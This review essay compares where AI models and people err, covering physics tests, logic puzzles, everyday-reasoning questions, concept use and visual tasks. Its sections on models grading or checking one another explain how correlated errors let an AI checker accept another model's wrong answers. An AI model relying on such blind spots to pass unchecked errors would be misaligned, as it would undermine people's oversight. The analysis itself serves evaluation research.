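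*Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026) found a similar concentration in newer models. The study used a 21-question physics test about relative motion that wasn't available online, so the models could not have memorized it. Each model answered every question 30 times. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97%, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 89%, and GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off averaged 73%. The average for 267 first-year physics students was 62%.

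On one question, about 84% of the students were right, but GPT-5.2 misread the picture and chose the same wrong option all 30 times. On another question that was hard for everybody, the models mostly chose a single wrong option, while the students' mistakes were spread over several.

Some of this concentration is unsurprising, because asking one model the same question 30 times is more like asking one student 30 times than asking 30 students. The complete failure on a question that most students found easy is better evidence of a non-human error. Turning reasoning on raised GPT-5.2's average to about 85%, so its scores without reasoning understate what it can do.

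A single word caused another odd failure. The students took the test in Italian, and the English translation of one question described a reference frame as "comoving", a word physicists associate with Einstein's relativity. GPT-5.2 got this question wrong in 97% of attempts, although 87% of the students had answered it correctly. When Tufino and colleagues changed "comoving" to "attached", the model was right 80% of the time. But the students never saw the word "comoving", so it might have misled them too.

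The mistakes people and models make can be more alike on other material. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* found that people and models often fail on the same everyday reasoning problems.

### Models share errors with one another

If models fail on different items from people but on similar items to each other, a second model is a poor substitute for a human check. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used two public collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions and counted how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong.

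| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

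Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. In the example with the students, two randomly chosen students who both missed the question would pick the same wrong option 36% of the time. Tempting options could therefore explain some of the agreement on HELM, but to explain all 60%, one wrong option would have to attract about three quarters of the wrong answers. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute, because two models that both gave the correct answer would then count as having made the same error.

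Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA, which adjusts for accuracy. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so question difficulty doesn't seem to be the main reason for the trend.

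### When one model checks another

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers. If the grader has no answer key, it may accept a wrong answer because it would have given the same one. Kim and colleagues simulated this by using one model's answers as the key for marking the others. This inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the same company as the grader. It also meant that correct answers were marked wrong when the grader's own answer was wrong.

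Goel and colleagues had nine models grade free-text answers from 39 models. One grader, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. Across all the graders, models whose mistakes resembled the grader's received higher scores, even after adjusting for accuracy.

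The size of this blind spot depends on how often each model is wrong as well as on how similar their errors are. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judge whether claims are true. If the models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

share of false claims that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

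Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation is 0.375, the same numbers as for the two solvers. Both models would then accept the same 10% of false claims (0.04 + 0.375 × 0.16 = 0.10). The second model would catch only half of the first one's mistakes, compared with 80% if their errors were unrelated.

Using a checker from a different model family may not help much. Lowering the correlation in this example to 0.275 would reduce the share of false claims that both models accept from 10% to 8.4%. Keeping the original correlation but cutting each model's error rate to 15% would reduce that share to 7%.

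Gorbett and colleagues found something similar with 15 open models, using simple classifiers to infer from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. The average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models treated as true was almost the same, at 9.8% and 8.9%. With another kind of classifier, this share was slightly higher for pairs from different families.

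They also describe a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. A model that accepts both the claim that 61 is smaller than 72 and the claim that it is larger must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they have made the same mistake. This check can't detect the shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

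Adding more models to a panel has limited value for the same reason. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label items from MultiNLI, the inference dataset described earlier, and two similar datasets. The average correlation between the models' errors on MultiNLI was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

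effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

People's errors were correlated too, but less strongly. By the same measure, people had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. Kohli took the majority choice of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Some of the models' shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

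### In what sense are the errors non-human?

Many model errors are not especially strange if we look only at the wrong answer. Models often choose an option that misleads students, and the puzzle errors that LeGris and colleagues could reconstruct mostly came from the same kinds of oversimplified rule in models and people. Nobody has reconstructed the other half of the puzzle errors, so the evidence is weaker for those.

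The models look less human when judged by where their errors occur, because the puzzles that were hard for them were often not the ones that were hard for people. A teacher might recognize a student's mistake in a model's wrong answer but still be unable to predict which questions the model would miss. GPT-5.2's failure on the physics question is also odd because the model did better than the average student on the test as a whole.

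## Do people also reason by association?

People's answers to a reasoning problem depend on what the problem is about as well as its logic. When a model solves a problem but fails after an irrelevant change of wording, critics often conclude that it was matching patterns instead of reasoning. Such an error distinguishes models from people only if people don't make it too.

### Content effects in people

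The best-known example is a card puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show D, F, 3 and 7. The task is to choose the cards that could disprove the rule "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other." The right choice is D and 7, because only a D paired with a number other than 3 would break the rule. Most people choose the D. They are much more likely to add the 3 than the 7, even though nothing on the back of the 3 could break the rule.

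Suppose instead that the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. The logic is the same, but many more people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

Belief bias is a similar effect in judging arguments. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*. The premises are that every student reads and that some readers write essays, and the conclusion is that some students write essays. The argument is invalid, since the readers who write essays might all be non-students, but people often accept it because the conclusion is true. They are much less likely to accept it when "write essays" is replaced with "are professors". In a 1983 experiment by Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of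 the time.

People can also see a link that isn't in the evidence, which psychologists call an illusory correlation. Someone may believe that an aching knee predicts rain because they remember the days when both happened, even if rain is just as common when the knee feels fine. A spurious correlation, by contrast, does exist in the training data, so a model that learns one is not making this error.

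### The same logic problems for people and models

Lampinen and colleagues gave newly written logic problems to almost 1,000 people and five models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2. People and all five models judged arguments more accurately when the believable answer was also the logical one. On much easier problems, such as working out what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, content had no clear effect on accuracy for either people or models.

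People's and models' errors were less alike on the card puzzle. The models were generally more accurate than people, who did no better than chance overall. People more often made the classic mistake of choosing the two cards the rule mentions, like D and 3, while the models more often chose a card like F, which can't break the rule. Part of this difference may come from the format, since people clicked on cards one at a time and the models had to give both in a single answer. Which errors the models made also depended somewhat on how the researchers scored their answers.

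Lampinen and colleagues suggest two reasons why models might have acquired belief bias. The models may have copied it from people's faulty arguments in the training text, or they may have learned it for the same reason people do, because most statements they encounter are believable and expecting believable ones usually works. The experiments can't distinguish these possibilities because the researchers didn't control the models' training data.

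Some newer models show the effect too. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested models on arguments such as "All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. Therefore some dogs are cats." The conclusion is false, but it follows from the premises (if there are any canines). They measured the content effect as:

content effect = ½ × [(accuracy on valid arguments with true conclusions − accuracy on valid arguments with false ones) + (accuracy on invalid arguments with false conclusions − accuracy on invalid arguments with true ones)]

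The result is 0 if a solver's accuracy doesn't depend on whether the conclusion is true, and 1 if the solver judges only by whether the conclusion is true.

| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100.0% | 97.3% |
| Valid, false conclusion | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 67.5% | 90.8% |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 98.0% | 97.1% |
| Content effect | 0.348 | 0.213 |
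| Content effect with step-by-step reasoning | 0.096 | 0.014 |

Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3 mostly erred by rejecting valid arguments with false conclusions. People in the 1983 experiment mostly made the opposite mistake, accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions. The comparison is rough because the two sets of arguments differed, but it shows that people and a model can both have a content effect but make different errors.

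Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. They found one pattern of internal activity that distinguished "valid" from "invalid" answers and a similar one that distinguished "true" from "false". Adding the true-or-false pattern while a model was evaluating an argument could change whether it labeled the argument valid. These models seem not to fully separate whether an argument is valid from whether its conclusion is true.

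### Soup on the table

Questions about everyday events test ordinary reasoning more fairly than card puzzles do. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, wrote 433 short questions about events such as spilling a drink, pushing a wagon or turning around. Many differed by only a word or two. Each question had two possible answers, and some asked for an event's outcome while others asked for its cause. The researchers tested 46 models and 142 people, not counting another 20 people they excluded for answering too quickly or failing attention checks.

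People were right 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The table shows four related questions and the results for people and one of the models, Gemma 3 27B. In all four questions, Ali turns on the stove.

| What the question says | What it asks | Right answer | People who were right | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The soup is on the stove | Does it get warmer or colder? | Warmer | 85% | Right |
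| The soup is on the table | Does it get warmer or colder? | Colder | 31% | Wrong |
| The soup gets warmer | Is it on the stove or the table? | Stove | 100% | Right |
| The soup gets colder | Is it on the stove or the table? | Table | 95% | Wrong |

Most people said that turning on a stove would warm soup that was on the table, as if a stove heats soup wherever it is. Yet almost everyone could infer from cold soup that it was on the table, so they knew that its location mattered. Gemma got both questions wrong.

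Gemma 4 12B, a mid-sized model that was right 61% of the time, matched people most closely. Studdiford and Lupyan sorted the questions into 11 categories and averaged the results for outcome and cause questions separately. Across these 22 averages, the correlation between human accuracy and the model's preference for the right answer was 0.89. For example, on questions that used compass directions, people and the model both did worse at saying where a nearby painting was after Ali turned around than where a distant city was. The correlation was much weaker for single questions, at 0.40 in a follow-up with 96 questions where only the object varied within each scenario.

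### Were people just careless?

To check whether people had been guessing or inattentive, Studdiford and Lupyan tested another 70 people and later repeated questions that those people had got wrong. The odds of a wrong answer the second time were about 3.8 times as high if the first answer had been wrong. People also wrote explanations defending their wrong answers.

This is good evidence against carelessness, but people would also repeat their answers if they had understood the question differently from the researchers. Someone who reads that soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove may reasonably assume that Ali is about to heat the soup. Some of the official answers are also doubtful. In one question, Ali throws a bowling ball, and the official answer, which only about 10% of people chose, is that the ball stays close to Ali. In another, a painting on Ali's left moves left, and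 the official answer appears to be that it ends up on Ali's right.

Questions like these make people look less accurate than they are. They also exaggerate how many errors people share with models, because when a person and a model both give a sensible answer, both are marked wrong. But ambiguity can't easily explain why people were twice as likely to say that the table got wet when Ali knocked over an empty teapot as when he knocked over an empty jar.

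### Removing parts of the model

Similar answers don't prove that people and models reach them in the same way. Studdiford and Lupyan therefore examined the models' attention heads, which they loosely call neurons. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens into the processing of the current one. The experiment had four main steps:

1. **Change the questions.** For each question, they wrote three versions that changed the right answer, such as replacing "North of Ali" with "South of Ali". Three others changed only an irrelevant detail, such as replacing the painting with a mountain.
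2. **Swap in one head's activity.** They recorded a head's activity while the model processed a changed question. They then ran the original question with that recorded activity in place of the head's own, and measured how much this changed the model's preference for the right answer.
3. **Classify the heads.** A head was "content-sensitive" if its activity mattered more when the irrelevant detail had changed. It was "abstraction-sensitive" if its activity mattered more when the relationship had changed.
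4. **Turn heads off.** They set the output of the most content-sensitive heads to zero and measured how well the model's answers still matched people's. They did the same with the most abstraction-sensitive heads and with randomly chosen ones.

When the researchers turned off content-sensitive heads, Gemma 4 12B quickly became less like people. Turning off abstraction-sensitive heads had less effect than turning off random ones. The same pattern appeared on average across 15 models, although the researchers used a faster approximation to identify the two kinds of head in this larger group.

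The model therefore did represent abstract relationships, but its resemblance to people depended more on the heads that responded to details. This is partly to be expected, because if people do better with a jar than with a teapot, a model can match that difference only through parts that distinguish jars from teapots. Across the 15 models, turning off content-sensitive heads also reduced the preference for right answers more than turning off random heads did, so some of the lost resemblance may come from general damage to the models.

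The experiment shows how some models produce humanlike answers, but it didn't involve turning off anything in a person's brain. Studdiford and Lupyan infer from the similarity that people probably use pattern matching too. They don't claim that people lack abstract models of the world, since a person who makes one of these mistakes can often recognize it on reflection.

### The best models were less like people

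DeepSeek-R1 answered 90% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.2 answered 87%, compared with a human average of 71%. Their answers resembled people's less than weaker models' answers did, mainly because the two models avoided mistakes that people often made. Pattern matching may explain why a mid-sized model resembles people, but it is unclear whether these stronger models do the same thing better or do something different. The researchers couldn't turn off parts of the closed models to find out.

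A model that is nearly always right makes few errors to compare with people's, so its pattern of errors will inevitably resemble theirs somewhat less. DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer reasoning for questions that people more often got wrong, even after the researchers accounted for question type. Some of the same questions may therefore have been difficult for the model even though it answered them correctly.

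### Does a mistake show a lack of ability?

A different explanation for the soup error is that people understand cause and effect well but don't always apply what they know. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, a person's underlying knowledge or ability, from performance, what the person actually does on a given occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction to explain why people who know a language still misspeak or lose track of long sentences.

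*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of babies, who drop their favorite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But in experiments, they stare longer at an object that floats without support, as if surprised. They may know that things fall but have poor control of their hands.

Studdiford and Lupyan reply that human errors in their study were too consistent and predictable to be lapses. This consistency rules out random slips, but limits on performance can also cause predictable errors. For example, almost everyone struggles with a sentence that has several clauses nested inside one another, and the usual explanation is limited memory, not ignorance of grammar.

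The same excuse should apply to models. According to *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), researchers often use the distinction to argue that a model's success doesn't prove ability, but rarely to argue that its failure doesn't prove inability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people in experiments may get instructions and practice questions, while models get neither. A model may also fail only because it can't give its answer in the required format.

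A test's format can make an error look stranger than it is. Firestone describes image-recognition networks that labeled patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When researchers asked people to choose from a few labels on the same list, people agreed with the networks more often than they would have by chance.

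Critics can also overestimate people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging a machine against an inflated idea of human ability. Lampinen and colleagues cite research in which even mathematicians got Wason's original kind of puzzle right less than half the time. But an average score may understate what people can do. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of people solving grid puzzles, cautions that its averages come from online workers paid at a particular rate and might change with different incentives or time limits.

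None of this means that people and models work alike, since two systems can give the same answer for different reasons. People and models make different mistakes on Wason's puzzle and on arguments with false conclusions, which suggests that they may also reach the same answers in different ways.

### What evidence would separate these views?

If people have good abstract models but apply them badly, they should make far fewer errors when given more time, a warning, or pencil and paper, even when the content is unfamiliar. If they mainly match patterns, this help should reduce errors less on unfamiliar content. In the card experiment, the slowest 15% of people did better than chance with realistic rules but not with arbitrary ones, which fits pattern matching somewhat better. But these people chose their own pace, and there were too few of them to rule out a small improvement on the arbitrary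 rules. Randomly assigning people to short or long time limits would be a better test.

*Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) compared people with trained AI agents because it is hard to tell whether an agent has learned an abstract rule or only the statistical patterns that usually accompany it. One way to find out is to create tasks that have the same patterns but not the rule. A solver that relies on the rule should do worse on these tasks, while one that relies on the patterns should do about as well as before.

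Researchers could test whether people and models share a mechanism by using a model to predict which new questions people will get wrong and which wrong answers they will give. Accurate predictions for new kinds of question would be much stronger evidence than a correlation across 22 averages. Testing the strongest models would require harder questions, so that the models made enough mistakes to compare with people's.

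## Why can a high exam score hide failures on easy questions?

A person who passes a hard exam can usually answer easy questions on the same subject, but a language model might not. Common benchmarks include questions from school and medical exams. A score on such an exam indicates a person's wider understanding only because of how people tend to misunderstand things, and a model might misunderstand them differently.

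### What an exam assumes

Teachers can't check everything a student might do with a concept, so they ask a few questions and infer the rest. A student who understands what a haiku is (by the usual school definition, a poem of three lines with 5, 7 and 5 syllables) should be able to define one, write one on any topic and recognize one among other poems. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that a few questions are enough because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, structured ways. A student who believes that the middle line has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single poem can expose the mistake.

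Their formal version starts with an interpretation, a function f that labels every relevant piece of text as a valid or invalid use of the concept. The text may be an example, such as a poem, or a definition. One interpretation, f*, is correct. A keystone set S is a minimal set of questions that only people with the correct interpretation get entirely right. In symbols, for every interpretation f that a person might hold:

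if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

Suppose people only ever hold the first three interpretations in this table. The entries show whether a poem is a haiku under each interpretation.

| Interpretation | 5-7-5 poem | 5-8-5 poem | 4-4-4 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct rule | Yes | No | No |
| The middle line has eight syllables | No | Yes | No |
| Any three-line poem is a haiku | Yes | Yes | Yes |
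| A model's interpretation | Yes | No | Yes |

The 5-8-5 poem alone is then a keystone set, because only a person who knows the correct rule rejects it. The model also rejects it, but wrongly accepts the 4-4-4 poem. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend, and the 4-4-4 poem is a "potemkin" for this model.

There are eight ways to accept or reject three poems. Four of them reject the 5-8-5 poem, but only one of those four is correct. Rejecting that poem is enough to show that a person understands because people never use the other three, but a model might. An exam designed for people is therefore a valid test of a model's understanding if models misunderstand only in ways that people do.

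A model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on other questions from the same source, but it may be much worse at using the same concepts in other ways. This can happen without a spurious cue, although a shortcut that works on exam questions is one possible cause.

### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choices) and 11 psychological biases. They treated a correct definition as the keystone, and the models gave one 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use each concept by judging whether an example fitted it, writing an example that met extra conditions, and editing an example to make it fit or stop fitting.

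The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. For the yes-or-no classification task, the researchers doubled this share so that guessing at random gives a rate of 1. The table includes the error rate before doubling.

| | Classifying (doubled) | Classifying (actual errors) | Writing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 24.5% | 0.23 | 0.29 |
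| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5% | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5% | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 33.0% | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| All seven models | 0.55 | 27.5% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The models therefore misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples, not more than half. They made mistakes more often when writing and editing, although the published figures appear to show the opposite.

Some of these mistakes may be differences of opinion rather than misunderstandings. The examples of psychological biases came from an online forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the majority view of three psychologists counted as the correct answer. Whether the writer of a post shows "naive cynicism", for example, is partly a matter of judgment. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified 41% of these examples but only 9% of the game theory ones, where the answers are less open to dispute.

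The writing task also tested more than understanding of the concept. A model might have to invent a game with three options per player, a set number of Pareto optimal outcomes (those where nobody can do better without making somebody else worse off) and no repeated payoffs. It could understand Pareto optimality and still fail by repeating a payoff. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every game theory task of this kind and Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 22% of them, but each model was given at most nine.

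### Would people do better?

The argument depends on people being able to use concepts they can define, but Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the tasks to a comparison group of people. People only wrote and labeled examples and graded the models' answers. To address the worry that the tasks might also be too hard for people, the researchers give examples of model errors they selected because people would rarely make them.

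Some of these errors are strange. GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognized that the word didn't rhyme. Few people who could explain the scheme would make this mistake without fixing it. But we can't tell from selected examples how often people would fail the other tasks.

People can also learn a definition without being able to apply it. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a student who can state the quadratic formula may need to use it a few times before a teacher is convinced that the student understands it. If so, the definition alone is not a keystone even for people, and a later error doesn't count as a potemkin. The researchers therefore also required several correct classifications before crediting a model with understanding. Models that met this stricter standard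 did only modestly better on further questions. The check is useful, but without human results, we still don't know how many errors students who passed the same test would make.

The formal argument also treats an interpretation as fixed, but people's answers were only moderately consistent when Studdiford and Lupyan repeated their questions. A wrong answer from a person or a model may therefore be a slip rather than a sign of a stable misunderstanding.

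### Models that disagree with themselves

Mancoridis and colleagues tested for such instability by having nine models write examples and non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, each model then judged whether its own text was an example. The models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases overall, or 0.22 on the doubled scale. The rate was about 32% for GPT-4o, 2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.5% for o3-mini.

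The researchers conclude that models have conflicting ideas of the same concept. That fits GPT-4o better than DeepSeek-R1, which misclassified almost a quarter of the examples people had prepared, but whose answers rarely contradicted each other. DeepSeek-R1 may have consistently misunderstood the concepts or disagreed with the people who labeled the examples. Its answers may also have contradicted each other less because the examples it wrote were easier to judge.

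A second, automatic test used MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects. When a model answered a question correctly, it wrote five related questions, answered them and graded its own answers. It also graded versions of the answers that it had deliberately made wrong. The grades differed from what the researchers expected about 31% of the time, or 0.62 on the doubled scale. They call this a lower bound on the potemkin rate, because the test misses cases where a model gives a wrong answer and then marks it correct.

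One of the paper's examples shows why "lower bound" may be too strong. Claude correctly answered that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, and correctly answered that they were third cousins. When it graded this answer, it marked it wrong. Many people would also lose track of the generations without drawing a family tree, so a model that understands the concept can still disagree with itself because of a slip.

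All of these models came out in 2024 or early 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems. But even for newer models, a correct definition is evidence of understanding only if solvers that can define a concept can usually also use it, and researchers have to test that separately for models.

### Expecting a model to fail like a person

People also make this assumption when they use models outside exams. Someone who sees a colleague solve a difficult equation will assume the colleague can count the chairs in a room. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied such assumptions in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They call the way people infer unseen abilities from observed ones the "human generalization function". Mancoridis and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models' abilities don't match the way people generalize.

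A user who relies on these expectations may leave incorrect answers unchecked. A teacher who knew only GPT-5.2's total score on the physics test, for example, would have had no reason to check the easy question it always missed.

However, how hard a question is for people is sometimes a good guide to how hard it is for models. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared people and models on 160 questions about which explanation best fits some facts. People answered 78.8% of the questions correctly on average. They scored 84.6% on questions that at least three quarters of the models got right, but only 48.7% on questions that at least three quarters of the models got wrong. The correlation between human and model accuracy across questions was 0.67, after adjusting for question length.

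That is much higher than for the colored grid puzzles, although the two studies used different models and methods. People's sense of what is hard may therefore help them predict a model's errors on one kind of task and mislead them on another.

### Right once or right every time?

Even when a question is easy for both people and models, a single correct answer doesn't guarantee another. Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If a model has an independent probability p of answering correctly on each try, then:

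probability of at least one correct answer in four = 1 − (1 − p)⁴

probability of four correct answers in four = p⁴

If a model has a 90% chance of success on each of four independent attempts, it has a 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once and about a 66% chance of succeeding all four times. The first probability is useful when somebody can check the answers and keep the best one. The second matters more when a model has to work without supervision.

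*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used this distinction to test 18 models on 544 elementary questions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front aren't steaming. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions form 136 families of four. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), each family has one original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but not the logic. A model gets credit for a family only if all 16 of its answers are correct, four for each question.

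The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On the stricter measure, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Claude Fable 5.2 got 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models got 18.6%.

The drop from about 97% to 86% is smaller than random errors would produce. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The best models' errors must therefore cluster in certain families, which makes them easier to anticipate than errors spread evenly over everything a model does.

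Kelly and colleagues also found that, with repeated tries, the top five models could solve every family at least once. This suggests that the models had the necessary abilities but used them unreliably, though luck could also produce this result. A model that can't count the mugs but guesses among three plausible numbers has an 80% chance of being right at least once in four tries.

Small error rates also matter in long tasks, as Rojas (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. If each step has an independent 97% chance of success and nothing corrects mistakes, an AI agent has about an even chance of completing 23 steps without an error.

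Consistency alone does not show that a model is right, since it can repeat the same wrong answer. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), 38 models answered graduate economics problems in five rounds. Adding an irrelevant detail lowered their accuracy from 55% to 44%, but their answers stayed about as stable. The stricter measure in *Humanity's First Exam* avoids this problem because it counts only correct answers.

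### How the questions were chosen

The questions in *Humanity's First Exam* are not a random sample of easy questions. Kelly and colleagues started with widely shared social media posts about elementary model errors, then wrote new questions testing similar skills. They kept a new question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure would look absurd.

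This selection makes the test useful for finding weaknesses but not for estimating how often models fail on easy questions in general. If the five models had answered a thousand other easy questions perfectly, those questions would not be in the test. The error rate of 2% to 4% on a single try is therefore probably higher than the rate on ordinary questions of the same difficulty.

Some questions may also have passed the filter by chance. Five models with four tries each make 20 attempts. If each attempt at a question has a 2% chance of failing, at least one of the 20 will fail about a third of the time. The question would then be included even though none of the models has much trouble with it. Later models will tend to score higher on such questions even if they are no more capable.

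The researchers also selected questions that people could answer. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters had to get each original question right, and that the raters' average accuracy on one attempt was 90.8%. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of all the test's questions correctly on one try. The best models therefore did better than people on a single try, even though the selection favored people over models.

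An occasional wrong answer on this test is therefore not necessarily a non-human error. The human average also isn't comparable to the models' 86%, which required 16 correct answers in a row. A person might miscount the mugs once through carelessness but would probably notice the mistake on a second look. To learn whether the models' unreliability is unusual, researchers would need to know how often people get all four versions of a question right, and whether they miss the same ones as the models.

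### Failures in seeing

In *Humanity's First Exam*, 73% of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception. Rojas gives the two main kinds as misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Visual errors were common partly because 58% of the questions include an image, but there were still about twice as many visual errors per image question as other errors per text question.

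The gap between people and models is much larger in Guo, Gu and colleagues' *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of what people infer from a picture or short video. Its 522 questions include whether a car would fit between two parked cars and why someone stops running after a bus. Twenty people answered 93.1% of the questions correctly. The best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6% correctly, and most models scored below 40%.

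Guo and colleagues started with 3,466 questions and dropped those that were ambiguous, required expert knowledge or could be answered by looking closely at only one part of the image. Each remaining question had unanimous approval in three rounds of review. This probably raised the human score, because it favored questions on which people agree. But unlike Kelly's team, they didn't choose questions based on whether models failed them, so the large gap between human and model scores is better evidence of a real difference than the failures in *Humanity's First Exam*.

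To check whether the wording gave away the answers, the researchers removed the images and videos, much as others hid the premise in tests of language inference. GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 6.6%, and it answered only four questions correctly on all three blind attempts. Guessing from the text therefore does not fully explain the 53.6% it scored with the images and videos.

Guo and colleagues then sorted 8,573 failed answers by cause:

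| Cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 53% | Misjudging an object's size or the direction it faces |
| Inferring what isn't shown | 41% | Missing a person's motive or an earlier event |
| Reasoning | 5% | Drawing the wrong conclusion from facts the model had identified correctly |

The most common specific failures were overlooking a decisive visual detail (21%) and misidentifying an object, a person or a person's role (20%). When at least five models failed a question, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason. These models may therefore be poor at catching one another's errors, as in the studies of shared errors on text.

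These categories describe the error in an answer, not what the model learned that caused it. A model might misjudge whether a car fits in a gap because its image processing loses information about size, or because cars in its training images usually fit the spaces beside them. Only the second would be a spurious correlation. Researchers could try to tell the two apart by changing only the size of the gap in the image.

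Some visual failures persist over repeated tries. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test with 2,876 questions about images, eight models all failed the same 461 questions on each of three runs. Accuracy on counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%. Inconsistent use of an ability could explain the failures in *Humanity's First Exam*, but it can't explain these 461 failures unless three runs were too few for the ability to appear.

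GPT-6 Astra had a higher total score than Qwen 3.8 Max but was worse at perceiving colors and at linking abstract concepts to images. Someone choosing a model to read color-coded charts would learn more from a test of that skill than from the overall ranking.

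## Do larger models, longer reasoning or retraining remove these errors?

Larger models, longer reasoning and changes in training each help with some of these errors, but several of these remedies also make others more common or harder to notice.

### Larger models

A larger model can learn more from the rare training examples that contradict a spurious cue. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) found that pretrained models did better on challenge sets such as HANS because they generalized from these examples. Larger models and more pretraining data improved the results further, especially when such examples were scarce. But the models didn't generalize to patterns that the training data hadn't covered.

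Later studies found no steady benefit from size. Zhou and colleagues tested Llama 2 on a set of reviews in which writing style was the cue, and found the 13-billion-parameter model less accurate and less robust than the 7-billion-parameter version. Shuieh and colleagues planted a pattern in 90% of the training examples for an instruction-following task. After KTO training, the models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters scored 45%, 33% and 42%, respectively.

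*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compared versions of the Tülu 3 model with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same examples. All three had learned to respond to certain cues in the prompt. For example, the phrase "Write a Python function" made the models leave out their usual introductory sentence. The smallest version followed such cues most consistently.

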